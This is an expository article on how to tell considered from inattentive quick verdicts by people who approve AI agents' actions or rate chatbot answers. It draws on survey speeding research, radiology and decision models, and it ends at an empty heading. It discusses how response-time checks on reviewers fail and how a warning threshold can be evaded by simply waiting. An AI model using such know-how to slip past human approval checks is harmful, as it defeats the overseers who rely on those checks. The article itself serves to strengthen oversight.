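# Telling conviction from inattention in fast human oversight judgments

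## What can a fast judgment mean?

People who oversee AI systems do much of that work through short verdicts, many of which take a few seconds. They approve or block the next step of an AI agent (a program that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by editing files or sending messages), and they rate chatbots' answers. Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a folder, and two reviewers each click "approve" after three seconds. One has handled the same request dozens of times and recognised from the folder's name that it holds temporary files, which are rebuilt automatically. The other clicked to dismiss the dialog box without considering the request. The log records the same verdict for both reviewers. Often the only other evidence in it is the response time, the interval between the case appearing and the reviewer giving a verdict, which in this example is also the same.

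Survey research, educational testing and medicine faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and most of the terms for it come from those fields.

### The basic terms

An oversight judgment is any verdict that a person, here called a reviewer, gives to check, rate or approve what an AI system does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the form of oversight that the major agent platforms have settled on, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information to a reviewer, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. A click after three seconds meets that standard whether or not the reviewer read the information.

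Developers also train models on ratings. People usually compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a separate model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model. A choice made without reading the answers goes into the data alongside the considered ones. Scalable oversight methods use a limited amount of human judgment to supervise AI work that is too large or too difficult for people to check in full. Each human judgment then covers more AI work, so a worthless one does more damage.

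As a technical term, conviction means a judgment that rests on the content of the case and that the person would repeat if asked again. Inattention means judging without taking in that content. A judgment made with conviction can still be wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that about half the students at the most selective American universities answer that the ball costs ten cents. The correct answer is five cents. Those students read the question, and many of them would presumably give the same answer tomorrow. Similarly, a reviewer can read faulty code, approve it, and approve it again if asked.

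Survey researchers use several terms for insufficient attention. Satisficing is giving an answer good enough to move on, with less thought than the question needs. Speeding is an extreme case of satisficing. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) define it as responding so fast that the person is unlikely to have read the question, let alone thought about it. Careless responding is answering with too little regard to what the items say, at any speed. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) detected it without timing the responses. They gave 1,112 Turkish students a paper questionnaire with one item that told them to tick "neutral", and 126 ticked something else. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) expect careless respondents to be faster than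 careful ones, but only one of the 14 unobtrusive signs of carelessness they compare uses response time. The others are based on long runs of the same answer, or on answers that contradict each other or depart from the usual pattern.

Carelessness also comes and goes. Ertuna and colleagues treat it as a state that depends on the survey and the surroundings as well as on the person, though personality predicts it to some degree. Fatigue and habituation can both bring it on over a shift. Fatigue is a decline in effort or capacity after long work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests reduce scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, and *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* cites interviews in which people who had answered the same kinds of questions for months said they coped by answering quickly. Habituation is the weakening of a response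 to one particular prompt, such as a dialog box, because the prompt keeps coming back, and it can affect even a rested reviewer.

### Four sources of a fast answer

The approval from someone who knew the folder is an example of practised recognition. Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of it, in which a cue in the situation lets the expert retrieve something from memory that supplies the answer. Klein's studies found that fire commanders under pressure usually generated one option, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they expected it to work. The researchers had initially guessed that commanders would compare two options. Nurses in a neonatal unit could identify infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how.

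According to Kahneman and Klein, such skill requires an environment with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. Oversight work may not provide that opportunity. A reviewer who approves agents' actions all day but never hears which ones went wrong has little chance to learn from the practice. The reviewer also cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a crude rule of thumb.

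Radiology research has measured fairly directly how much experts can recognize at a glance. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) showed 39 experienced readers 160 mammograms for half a second each and asked how likely each was to be abnormal. The readers repeated the task at least a month later. For a randomly chosen pair of one cancer image and one normal image, the average reader rated the cancer image higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This ability comes from training, since untrained viewers in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* stayed at chance even with no time limit.

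But individual readers were inconsistent. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of ratings match perfectly, the median reader scored 0.52 against their own earlier ratings, and only 13 of the 39 reached 0.6, a common minimum for research. Ratings averaged over all the readers scored 0.96. So the half-second impression rests on something real in the image, but one reader's impression is too noisy to count as conviction, which has to hold when the same person is asked again. Among the 20 images that a reader found most suspicious, on average 11 showed cancer and 2 were normal. Among the 20 least suspicious, 5 showed cancer and 4 were normal, a difference that chance could explain. A reader's quick suspicion was therefore credible, but a quick sense that all was well was very weak evidence. This is a concern for oversight, where most fast judgments are approvals, although a reviewer at a screen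 can choose to keep looking and these readers could not.

A fast answer can also come from an existing opinion. Conrad and colleagues note that a respondent with a ready-made answer will be much quicker than one who meets the issue for the first time, and they concede that this legitimate speed is hard to tell from speeding. In oversight, the opinion is often about a class of cases. A reviewer who decided last month that no agent should email customers unsupervised can reject such a request as soon as they see the word "customers". This is conviction as long as the reviewer read enough to see that the opinion applies. Unlike recognition, it requires a settled view but no skill at spotting faults.

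Then there is the deliberate choice not to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts it bluntly: a reviewer who skims a code change is making a cost-benefit decision, and when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out where the line falls in a simple model. Let κ be the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs someone later if it slips through. Checking pays only if the AI's error rate is above

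q† = κ / (c − R).

If a defect takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and missing it loses 600 minutes downstream, the threshold error rate for checking is about 0.85 percent. If the downstream loss is 60 minutes, the threshold is 10 percent. So if an AI errs in 3 percent of cases, a sensible reviewer would spend about six minutes checking each output when a missed defect loses 600 minutes, and would not check at all when it loses 60.

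Lijo's reviewer counts downstream losses as their own. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop that assumption. In their model, the worker weighs personal benefit against personal effort, while the institution has its own stakes in the outcome. Handing work to the AI with little checking can therefore be the best choice for the worker and a loss for the institution, even though the model includes no bias or lapse. Two workers who differ only slightly in how well they detect errors may also end up with quite different habits, one verifying the AI's work and the other approving it unread.

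This kind of approval is based on a belief about error rates and stakes across a whole class of cases, so it fits neither conviction nor inattention. The reviewer would have approved a faulty action just as readily, which means the approval does not depend on the content of the case. But the reviewer was not inattentive, because they made a decision that they could defend and would make again. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as recognising when closer evaluation is needed and re-engaging at the right moment. Skipping a trivial case is not a failure by that standard, but it becomes a problem when whoever reads the log counts the approval as a check.

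The remaining source of fast judgments is unintended inattention. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users, who described both this and the deliberate kind. One knowingly approved things unread and called it "more of a discipline problem." Another said of busy days, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A third noticed the lapse only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. The same person could skip checks on purpose in one situation and fail to notice a lapse in another, and no single behaviour reliably indicated which was happening. Twelve people's recollections of their own habits are weak evidence of how common each kind is, but they are enough to show that both occur.

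Rest or a change of task might help a reviewer whose attention has drifted, but it would do nothing for one who has concluded that checking is not worth the time. That reviewer will respond to higher stakes, easier checking or better information about the error rate. Outcomes alone often cannot show which kind of reviewer one has. Lijo discusses an experiment in which consultants with an AI model worked faster and were more often wrong on a task that the model handled badly. Either too much trust in the model or an accurate view of it combined with low stakes would produce that pattern, and the published data fit both. Judging that someone looks too little also requires a standard for how much looking the job deserves, which is why *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the optimal amount of monitoring before it judges anyone complacent.

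### Why being right is not enough

Ignoring speed and checking only whether the reviewer's verdicts are correct works badly when faults are rare. Suppose 97 of every 100 actions are fine. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 97 times. A second reviewer reads each case, catches two of the three faulty actions, wrongly blocks two good ones, and is also right 97 times. A third catches all three faults but blocks four good actions, and is right 96 times, which is fewer than the reviewer who never looked.

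These reviewers differ in their miss rate, the share of faulty cases they approve. It is 100 percent for the reviewer who never looked, 33 percent for the one who caught two faults, and zero for the one who caught all three. But the rate depends on three cases in a hundred, and in real work perhaps nobody knows which three are faulty. Agreement between reviewers is also a weak measure, because two people who approve everything agree perfectly.

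### Speed against difficulty

Speed does carry some information, then, and accuracy alone does not make it redundant. How much it carries can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should shift a prior belief. All the numbers in this example are invented. Say that on any given case the chance that the reviewer is attentive, in the sense of having taken in the content, is 80 percent. (The deliberate skipper counts as inattentive for this purpose.) Inattentive reviewers answer fast 90 percent of the time, whatever the case, because difficulty cannot slow down someone who has not looked. Attentive reviewers answer fast on a share f of cases, and f falls as the cases get harder. After a fast answer, the chance that the reviewer was attentive is

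0.8 × f / (0.8 × f + 0.2 × 0.9).

| Kind of case | Attentive reviewers answer fast (f) | Chance of attention after a fast answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 76% |
| Middling | 30% | 57% |
| Hard | 5% | 18% |

A fast answer barely moves the estimated probability that the reviewer was attentive from 80 percent on an easy case, but on a hard case it makes inattention more likely than not, even though the response time could be three seconds in every row. If the three kinds of case were equally common, a pipeline that ignored difficulty would assign 61 percent to every fast answer, which is too low for the easy cases and far too high for the hard ones.

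The chance that a fast reviewer had looked at the case also depends on how common inattention is. Ertuna and colleagues put the usual rate of careless responding in research samples at 8 to 12 percent, with estimates across studies ranging from 3 to 46 percent. If one reviewer in ten is inattentive instead of one in five, the chances in the table become 88, 75 and 33 percent. The order is the same, but a one in three chance that the reviewer had looked makes a fast answer on a hard case weak grounds for an accusation.

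The hard part in practice is estimating f. The speed of the whole pool is not a good guide, because the pool includes inattentive reviewers. In the example, 22 percent of all answers to hard cases are fast, more than four times the rate among attentive reviewers. Difficulty also depends partly on the reviewer, and someone may recognise at once a case that most reviewers find hard. Kahneman and Klein find that professionals are typically expert in some of their tasks and not in others, so an auditor who is reliable on accounts receivable may be much less reliable on signs of fraud.

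## Why can speed go with both higher and lower accuracy?

Attentive people usually answer easy cases faster and more accurately than hard ones, but they make more mistakes when told to hurry. Whether a fast answer is likely to be right therefore depends on why it was fast. Psychologists explain both patterns with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two limits and triggers an answer.

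### Evidence and caution

The statistics behind the drift-diffusion model date from the 1940s. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, illustrates the problem with an inspector deciding whether a batch of goods has too many defects to accept. Alan Turing, Abraham Wald and others independently worked out that the inspector can save a great deal of time by checking items one by one and stopping once the evidence is strong enough for an acceptable error rate. The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of this procedure. According to Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, no other procedure reaches a given accuracy in a shorter average time.

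Suppose a reviewer has to approve or block an agent's action. In the model, the reviewer keeps a running tally that starts at zero. At each moment, the evidence they take in moves the tally up, toward approval, or down, toward blocking. They approve if it reaches +a and block if it reaches −a. Each movement is part signal and part noise, so the tally fluctuates and sometimes reaches the wrong limit first.

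The drift, v, is the average rate at which the tally moves toward the correct answer. It is high when the case is clear or the reviewer knows what to look for, low when the case is unclear, and zero when the reviewer takes in nothing relevant. The limit, a, is the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before answering, and so reflects their caution. Modellers usually set the noise to 1. *Semantic influences on object detection* explains that this lets them read v as a signal-to-noise ratio.

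Two formulas follow, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets out:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as av grows. With no drift, accuracy is 50 percent and the mean time is a². The same formulas can describe a choice between two chatbot answers, with v as the difference in how much the person values them, so researchers also use choice times to estimate the strength of preferences.

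Accuracy depends only on the product of a and v, so extra caution and clearer evidence improve it in the same way. But more caution makes the reviewer slower, while clearer evidence makes them faster. Times in the table are in seconds.

| Reviewer | a | v | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, moderate evidence | 1.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 95% |
| Hasty, moderate evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 73% |
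| Medium caution, weak evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Medium caution, clear evidence | 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Fairly hasty, weak evidence | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 67% |

When a reviewer facing moderate evidence lowers their caution from 1.5 to 0.5, they answer in about a sixth of the time, but their error rate rises from 5 to 27 percent. A reviewer who keeps the same caution but moves from weak to clear evidence answers in about half the time, and their error rate falls from 27 to 2 percent. In the last two rows, both reviewers average 0.48 seconds, yet one is almost always right and the other is wrong a third of the time, so someone reading a log could not tell them apart by their average response time.

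If those two reviewers judged the same cases again with fresh noise, the one with clear evidence would repeat 96 percent of their verdicts. The hasty one would repeat 56 percent, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected from coin flips. Conviction requires a high repeat rate, but a reviewer who approves everything unread would also repeat every verdict.

With enough judgments whose correct answers are known, one can work backwards from accuracy and mean time to caution and evidence. If p is the accuracy and T the mean decision time, then

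av = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)) and a / v = T / (2p − 1).

An accuracy of 98 percent and a mean time of 0.48 seconds give av of about 2 and a/v of about 0.5, so a = 1 and v = 2. An accuracy of 67 percent at the same speed gives a = 0.71 and v = 0.5. This calculation works for a batch of cases of similar difficulty, but not for a single verdict, which has no accuracy rate.

It also requires subtracting the time not spent deciding. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that the observed time usually includes the time a person needs to perceive and encode the question. Pressing the key also takes time. This non-decision time can make up most of the total. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) estimates it at about 0.42 seconds in a simple laboratory task where students took 0.55 to 0.66 seconds to respond.

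### What happens when people speed up

That task was the first of three experiments Ratcliff and McKoon used to test the model. Fifteen students watched dots on a screen, some of which moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and pressed a key to give the direction. As the share of dots moving together rose from 5 to 50 percent, accuracy rose from 58 to 94 percent and the mean response time fell by about 110 milliseconds. The researchers could fit the model to all six levels of difficulty by changing only the drift.

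In their next experiment, the researchers kept the dots the same but told fourteen students to answer as fast as possible in some blocks of trials and as accurately as possible in others. The instruction to be fast shortened median response times by 120 to 200 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by zero to six percentage points. This time the researchers could explain the difference between the blocks by moving only the limits.

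A loss of at most six points is fairly small for the time saved. In the formulas, extra caution has diminishing returns, so haste can sometimes reduce accuracy only slightly. For a reviewer with clear evidence (v = 2), lowering a from 1.5 to 1 saves about a third of the time and reduces accuracy only from 99.8 to 98.2 percent. Lowering it again to 0.5 reduces accuracy to 88 percent. So an employer who keeps telling reviewers to speed up may see little harm at first and much more later, even though the request seems the same.

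People also change their caution without any instruction. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2011), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, found that people new to a task favoured accuracy over the rate at which they earned rewards, and that this bias shrank greatly with practice. A reviewer who gets faster over several weeks may have learned to see faults more readily, or may have started deciding on less evidence. Accuracy would rise in the first case and fall in the second, though the times could look alike.

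The relationship between speed and accuracy also depends on who decides when to stop. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) points out that when an experimenter cuts people off at a set time, those given longer should choose better because they have learned more. When people decide for themselves when to stop, a long deliberation often means the case was hard. They may also start out aiming for a certain level of confidence and gradually settle for less as the effort mounts, as Lee, Daunizeau and Pezzulo propose in *Evidence or Confidence* (2023). On that account, a slow verdict can rest on weaker grounds than a quick one, which is a reason not to treat slowness as proof of care.

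### Why fast answers are often right

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) states that when the model's drift and limits are fixed, the time a decision takes has the same distribution whichever option the person chooses. So among equally difficult cases, the speed of an answer carries no information about whether it is correct.

Fast answers can be more accurate than slow ones when the data mix cases of different difficulty. In Ratcliff and McKoon's example, people answer easier cases in 400 milliseconds on average and get 5 percent wrong, and answer harder cases in 600 milliseconds and get 20 percent wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, correct answers average 491 milliseconds and errors 560. Fast answers are more often right in the combined data only because more of them come from easy cases. A manager who saw this pattern in a log would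 be wrong to conclude that the reviewer judges best when quick, and a reviewer would be wrong to try to improve by hurrying.

Errors can also be faster than correct responses. If the tally sometimes starts closer to the wrong limit, perhaps because the person was already leaning that way before the case appeared, it can reach that limit quickly. Ratcliff and McKoon note that errors are typically slow when a task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and usually fast when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed. Modellers can reproduce either pattern by letting both the drift and the starting point vary from trial to trial. This flexibility improves the model's fit, but it also means that the relative speed of errors has no single interpretation.

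Confidence is related to speed in much the same way. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) had four people judge the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle toward one of four targets. They chose left or right for the direction and top or bottom for high or low confidence, so they reported both in one movement. All four were faster and more accurate when they were confident. The sample is small, but each person showed the effect clearly over many trials.

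They were also confident in some of their errors. For three of the four, confidence in wrong answers rose as the motion became stronger. The researchers suggest that strong motion speeds up right and wrong decisions alike, and that people take a quick decision as a sign that they are right. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024) likewise argue in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* that elapsed time directly affects how sure people feel. If so, a reviewer's confidence is not independent confirmation of a fast verdict, because some of the confidence comes from the speed.

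But Hellmann and colleagues also cite experiments in which telling people to hurry made them less confident. People seem to have some sense of whether they answered early because the evidence was clear or because someone was rushing them.

The link between speed and confidence is also weak. *The Confidence Database* (Rahnev, Desender and colleagues, 2020) pooled 76 datasets with 4,089 participants and correlated each person's confidence ratings with their choice times. The average correlation was −0.24, so choice time accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in a typical person's confidence. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.21 across people, so for someone one standard deviation above the average, the correlation was close to zero. A rule that inferred confidence from speed would therefore work for some reviewers but not others.

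### Answers that rest on no evidence

The basic drift-diffusion model assumes that even a hasty person looks at the case, so it doesn't describe a reviewer who clicks "approve" as soon as a dialog box appears. Ollman's fast-guess model from the 1960s, which Heitz describes, does cover this behavior. In that model, people either guess at once or take the time to decide properly on each trial. The only effect of pressure to be fast is to increase the share of guesses.

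If g is the share of guesses, guesses are right half the time and proper decisions are always right, then

accuracy = 1 − g / 2

mean time = g × (guess time) + (1 − g) × (decision time).

Suppose a guess takes 0.2 seconds and a decision takes 0.5. With no guesses, accuracy is 100 percent and the mean time is 0.5 seconds. If half the answers are guesses, accuracy is 75 percent and the mean time is 0.35 seconds. Mean time and accuracy fall together along a straight line as the share of guesses rises, and someone who saw only these averages could easily mistake the person for a slightly less careful decider.

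With this model, we can calculate the true decision time by removing lucky guesses from the correct answers. All errors are guesses, so their average time is the guess time. Guesses are right as often as wrong, so the correct answers include as many lucky guesses as there are errors. In the example, errors are 25 percent of answers and average 0.2 seconds, while correct answers are 75 percent and average 0.4 seconds. Removing the lucky guesses gives a true decision time of (0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.5 seconds.

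Yellott tested the fast-guess model by having people tell colours apart under various deadlines. The model predicts that the estimated guess time and decision time stay the same as the deadline changes, and they barely changed. But the colours may have been so easy to tell apart that guessing was the only way to go faster. Swensson then used a harder task, judging which of two rectangles was longer. People guessed on some trials, but after Swensson excluded the likely guesses, the accuracy of the remaining answers still varied with response time, which the model does not allow. Heitz adds that the model requires errors to be faster than correct answers on average, and often they are not.

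Ratcliff and Kang (2021) reanalysed an experiment by Rafiei and Rahnev and found that both kinds of speed can occur in the same person. Twenty people had judged the tilt of a striped patch at five levels of contrast and under five degrees of time pressure, and each completed nearly 5,000 trials. Rafiei and Rahnev had concluded that the drift-diffusion model could not account for the results, but Ratcliff and Kang suspected that many of the answers were not decisions.

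Accuracy at the shortest response times suggested that participants were guessing. In the trials under the greatest time pressure, 51.7 percent of answers faster than 300 milliseconds were correct, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Someone who had seen even a little of the tilt should have done better, at least on the high-contrast patches. All but one participant had answers as fast as 31 milliseconds, too soon to be a reaction to anything on the screen. For some participants, the response times had two peaks, one for guesses and one for real decisions. Others guessed nearly all the time. Rafiei and Rahnev had discarded answers faster than 150 milliseconds as too quick to be genuine, but accuracy began to rise above chance only at about 300 milliseconds.

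Ratcliff and Kang then fitted a mixture model in which each answer is either a random guess or the result of a drift-diffusion process. The estimated share of guesses was 74 percent under the greatest time pressure, 20 percent at the next level, and zero at the three slower levels. The fitting procedure rounded any estimate below 10 percent down to zero, so it may have missed occasional guessing. Time pressure also lowered caution in the answers that weren't guesses. The drift depended on contrast and could stay the same at every level of pressure. Rushed people looked less often and settled for less evidence, but when they did look, they took in information about as well as before.

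### Why the clock cannot sort single answers

The 300-millisecond line worked for identifying guessing in a large group of answers, but it works less well for filtering out individual guesses. In Ratcliff and Kang's fit, guesses take 262 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 51, and about 23 percent take longer than 300 milliseconds, a range that also includes real decisions. Raising the line would catch more guesses but would also throw out the quickest real decisions, which tend to come from the clearest cases.

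Ballard, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Using mixture modeling to examine differences in perceptual decision-making*, describe this overlap as normal. Only answers too fast for a person to have perceived anything are certain to be guesses. The researchers estimate each person's share of guesses, and how well that person does when attending, without sorting individual answers. Survey researchers use similar mixture models for questionnaires. Such a model can estimate that about a fifth of a person's answers under pressure were guesses, but it can give only a probability that any particular answer was one.

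Guesses can also be slow. In the model that Ballard and colleagues use, each possible answer has its own tally, and the first tally to reach the limit determines the answer. When a person fails to attend to the case, both tallies grow at the same average rate, so the answer is random and tends to come later than an attentive one. The drift-diffusion formulas, in which only noise moves an inattentive person's tally, give a similar result. For a reviewer with a = 1, the mean decision time is 0.48 seconds with clear evidence and 1 second with none. Someone whose mind has wandered but who still waits for the tally to reach the usual limit would therefore be slower than a colleague who saw the answer at once. Inattention produces fast answers only when the person also stops caring how much evidence they have.

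Poor accuracy does not prove inattention either. Ballard and colleagues compared psychology students, paid local volunteers and paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a moving-dots task, the online workers were about 13 percentage points less accurate than the students. In another experiment that involved judging brightness, online workers recruited in the same way did slightly better than the students. If online workers generally paid less attention, they should presumably have done worse at both.

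### When most cases are fine

In most of these experiments the two answers are correct equally often, but in oversight most actions are fine, and that alone makes approvals faster. In Ratcliff and McKoon's third experiment, for example, seventeen students judged which way dots were moving after being told that the dots would go one way on 75 percent of trials in the coming block. They answered faster and more accurately when the dots went the expected way than when they did not. The main change in the fitted model was in the starting point, which moved from midway between the two limits to about a third of the way from the expected answer's limit to the other.

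A worked example shows what this can do to oversight. Take a reviewer with a = 1, and let the evidence have strength 1, pointing toward approval when the action is fine and toward blocking when it is faulty. If the tally starts at s instead of zero, the chance of approval is

(1 − exp(−2v(a + s))) / (1 − exp(−4av)),

where v is 1 for a fine action and −1 for a faulty one.

| Starting point | Fine actions blocked | Faulty actions approved | Mean time to approve | Mean time to block |
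|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway (s = 0) | 12% | 12% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Halfway to approval (s = 0.5) | 3% | 36% | 0.42 | 0.99 |

If 97 of every 100 actions are fine, the shift in starting point raises the reviewer's overall accuracy from 88 to 96 percent. It also speeds up their work but triples their miss rate. Approval times can't be used to detect the extra misses, because in this model a mistaken approval takes as long, on average, as a correct one. Tallies that end in approval follow the same sort of path whether the action was fine or faulty, although faulty actions produce fewer of them.

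In the extreme case, a reviewer approves without looking. With a = 1 and v = 1, a reviewer who starts from the midpoint stops when they are 88 percent sure. But if 97 percent of actions are fine, they are 97 percent sure before the case appears, and would have no reason to look if they only wanted to make the most correct decisions per unit of time. Ratcliff and Kang cite a similar result by Simen and colleagues, who found that fast guesses sometimes earn the most reward per unit of time when one answer is much more common than the other.

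Unequal base rates also make accuracy a poor test for guessing. A guesser scored about 50 percent in the tilt experiment, but when nearly all actions are fine, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right. High accuracy among the fastest answers therefore doesn't show that reviewers assessed the actions. The equivalent test is whether reviewers answering at a given speed approve faulty actions less often than fine ones. If they approve both equally often, their verdicts at that speed do not depend on the cases.

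### From dots to documents

Ratcliff and McKoon restrict their model to single-stage decisions with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. In *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) allow that it may apply to somewhat slower decisions, but they suspect that in much longer ones people try again when their first attempt fails. Some oversight judgments, such as recognising a familiar permission request, might fit within these limits, but reviewing a code change does not. A reviewer may read the description, open a file, notice an unfamiliar function, look it up and return to the change, and could make a mistake at any of these steps.

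Evidence also arrives differently in code review than in a moving-dots task. The dots supply weak evidence of one kind at a steady rate, so looking twice as long yields about twice as much. A 200-line change may contain 199 harmless lines and one that deletes a database. A reviewer who stops after 150 lines may have seen a lot of evidence for approval and none about the harmful line. Time spent is then a poor measure of caution, because a correct decision depends on reaching that line.

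The part of the response time that laboratory researchers subtract is also a much bigger problem here. For dots, it is under half a second and varies little. For a written request, it includes reading time, which may make up most of the total and depends on the length of the text, the reader's speed and how much of the text the reader has seen before. A reviewer who read every word and one who skipped half of them could spend equally long deciding and differ only in reading time. So we can't use the formulas to infer a reviewer's level of caution from three seconds on a permission dialog without knowing how long the dialog takes to read.

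## How short is too short to have read the case?

Survey researchers often estimate the minimum time needed to read a question and treat any faster answer as speeding. This works only if the estimate is roughly right, and it doesn't show what people were doing when they took longer.

### A minimum time per word

Conrad and colleagues set their limit at 350 milliseconds per word, reasoning that most people cannot read faster than that, let alone think about an answer. *Speeding in Web Surveys* (Zhang and Conrad, 2014) used 300. For a 40-word question, these limits come to 14 and 12 seconds.

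Many people read faster than either limit allows. Conrad and colleagues cite a median of about 215 milliseconds per word for American college students, or 8.6 seconds for the same 40 words. An ordinary student could therefore read everything, answer after ten seconds, and still count as speeding under both rules. Zhang and Conrad accept this, and use the limit to find people who often fall below it, not to decide whether a particular person read a particular question.

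The alternative is to compare people with each other. Leiner (2019), in *Too Fast, too Straight, too Weird*, divides the typical (median) time for each page of a questionnaire by the respondent's time, so a person who spends 10 seconds on a page that typically takes 20 scores 2. Leiner then averages the page scores, capping each at 3 so that one accidentally skipped page does not distort the average. In three of four studies, an average of about 1.3 best separated careless from careful respondents, but Leiner recommends flagging only people above 2.0, to avoid discarding too many good records.

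A relative limit needs no word count, and it adjusts for slow-loading pages and awkward layouts. But it depends on how fast everyone else works, so if most of a team has stopped reading, it will flag only the fastest of them. Suppose the median reviewer spends four seconds on a 40-word permission request. Leiner's rule would then flag only people who take less than two seconds. A reviewer who takes three would pass, although a typical college student would need almost three times as long to read the request.

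The absolute limit has the opposite weakness, because it counts words the person may not need to reread. Conrad and colleagues gave one group the same questions in two successive months. Without any message about speed, 37 percent of them sped at least once in the first month and 53 percent in the second. The researchers suggest that some people recognised the questions and skimmed them. Permission requests are far more repetitive. If 36 of a request's 40 words are the same every time and only a file path and a command change, counting only the four new words lowers the limit from 14 seconds to 1.4, at 350 milliseconds per word. A fair minimum for an experienced reviewer would allow only enough time to find and read the new words.

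### Do people who speed give worse answers?

Zhang and Conrad studied speeding in a survey of 5,523 members of a Dutch panel. On average, people sped on about 15 of 54 questions. They were fairly consistent, since 65 percent of the quarter who sped most in the first half of the questionnaire were also in the top quarter for the second half.

The survey included eight lists of statements to rate on a single scale. Straightlining means choosing the same answer for every statement in a list. It takes little effort, and on some lists it makes no sense. One list on immigration, for instance, included statements that asylum should be easier to obtain and that the country had too many people of foreign origin.

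| List | Straightlined, among people who sped on it | Straightlined, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration (8 statements) | 32.4% | 0.9% |
| Marriage (7 statements) | 30.6% | 0.7% |
| Whether mothers should work (4 questions) | 49.6% | 26.9% |

On the two long lists, nearly a third of speeders straightlined (gave every item the same answer), while almost nobody who took their time did. The gap is much smaller on the short list about working mothers, probably because a person can sincerely want the same arrangement for children of every age. So a run of identical answers is strong evidence of carelessness only where a careful person would be unlikely to give one. In oversight, when nearly every action is fine, a careful reviewer would also produce a long run of approvals, so the run is weak evidence of carelessness.

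About two thirds of the speeders on the immigration list did not straightline. Some may have clicked in other patterns, and some may have read quickly. People under 35 were far more likely to speed persistently than people over 65, but persistent speeding was linked to straightlining about equally at every age. It went with a much larger rise in straightlining among less educated respondents than among university graduates. Zhang and Conrad suggest that the limit could be lower for more educated people, who can presumably read faster without missing as much.

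### Asking people to slow down

If people speed because they believe nobody is watching, telling them that someone has noticed might slow them down. Conrad and colleagues tried this in six web survey experiments, using seven questions in each. When a respondent in the test group answered faster than the limit, the survey displayed a message saying so and asking whether they wanted to reconsider. The control group saw no message.

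Without the message, 37 to 85 percent of the control group sped at least once, depending on the experiment. With the message, people who had sped did so on 10 to 24 percent fewer questions, although in one of the six experiments the overall difference was small enough to be due to chance. Showing the message once worked about as well as showing it every time. The message also worked as well late in a questionnaire as early, even though people sped more by then, when they were presumably tired.

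It is much less clear whether the answers improved. One experiment used simple arithmetic and probability questions, so the researchers could mark the answers. They counted a person as accurate if at least six of the seven answers were right. Among people who had sped, 22.6 percent of those in the group that got messages met that standard, compared with 22.0 percent of those in the control group. People who went back and changed an answer were no more accurate than people who did not.

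Among people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, 22 percent met the standard with the message, compared with 16 percent without it. The researchers had reasoned that extra effort would help most where the questions were neither too easy nor too hard. But only 34 percent of graduates in the control group met the standard, so the questions can hardly have been too easy for them. Both of the other education groups did slightly worse with the message, though chance could explain the differences. With three groups to test, a result this strong would appear in at least one of them by chance about one time in eight even if the message did nothing, so the one improvement is weak evidence that slowing people down made them more accurate.

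A promise to read each question carefully helped the graduates more. In the same experiment, the researchers asked half of the respondents to make this promise at the start, and 99 percent of those asked agreed. Those asked sped through 2.0 questions on average, compared with 2.4 for the others. Among graduates, the share who met the accuracy standard rose from 27 to 39 percent, but the other two groups showed no clear change.

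The effect on straightlining was similarly mixed. In the arithmetic experiment, people who had seen the message were less likely to straightline on a later list (9.5 percent, compared with 12.8 percent of the control group). The three other experiments that included such lists showed no reliable effect. It is therefore easier to make people take longer than to make them think harder. A reviewer who learns that approvals under 14 seconds trigger a warning can avoid it by waiting, after which their response time is less informative.

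### Finding people who were careless on request

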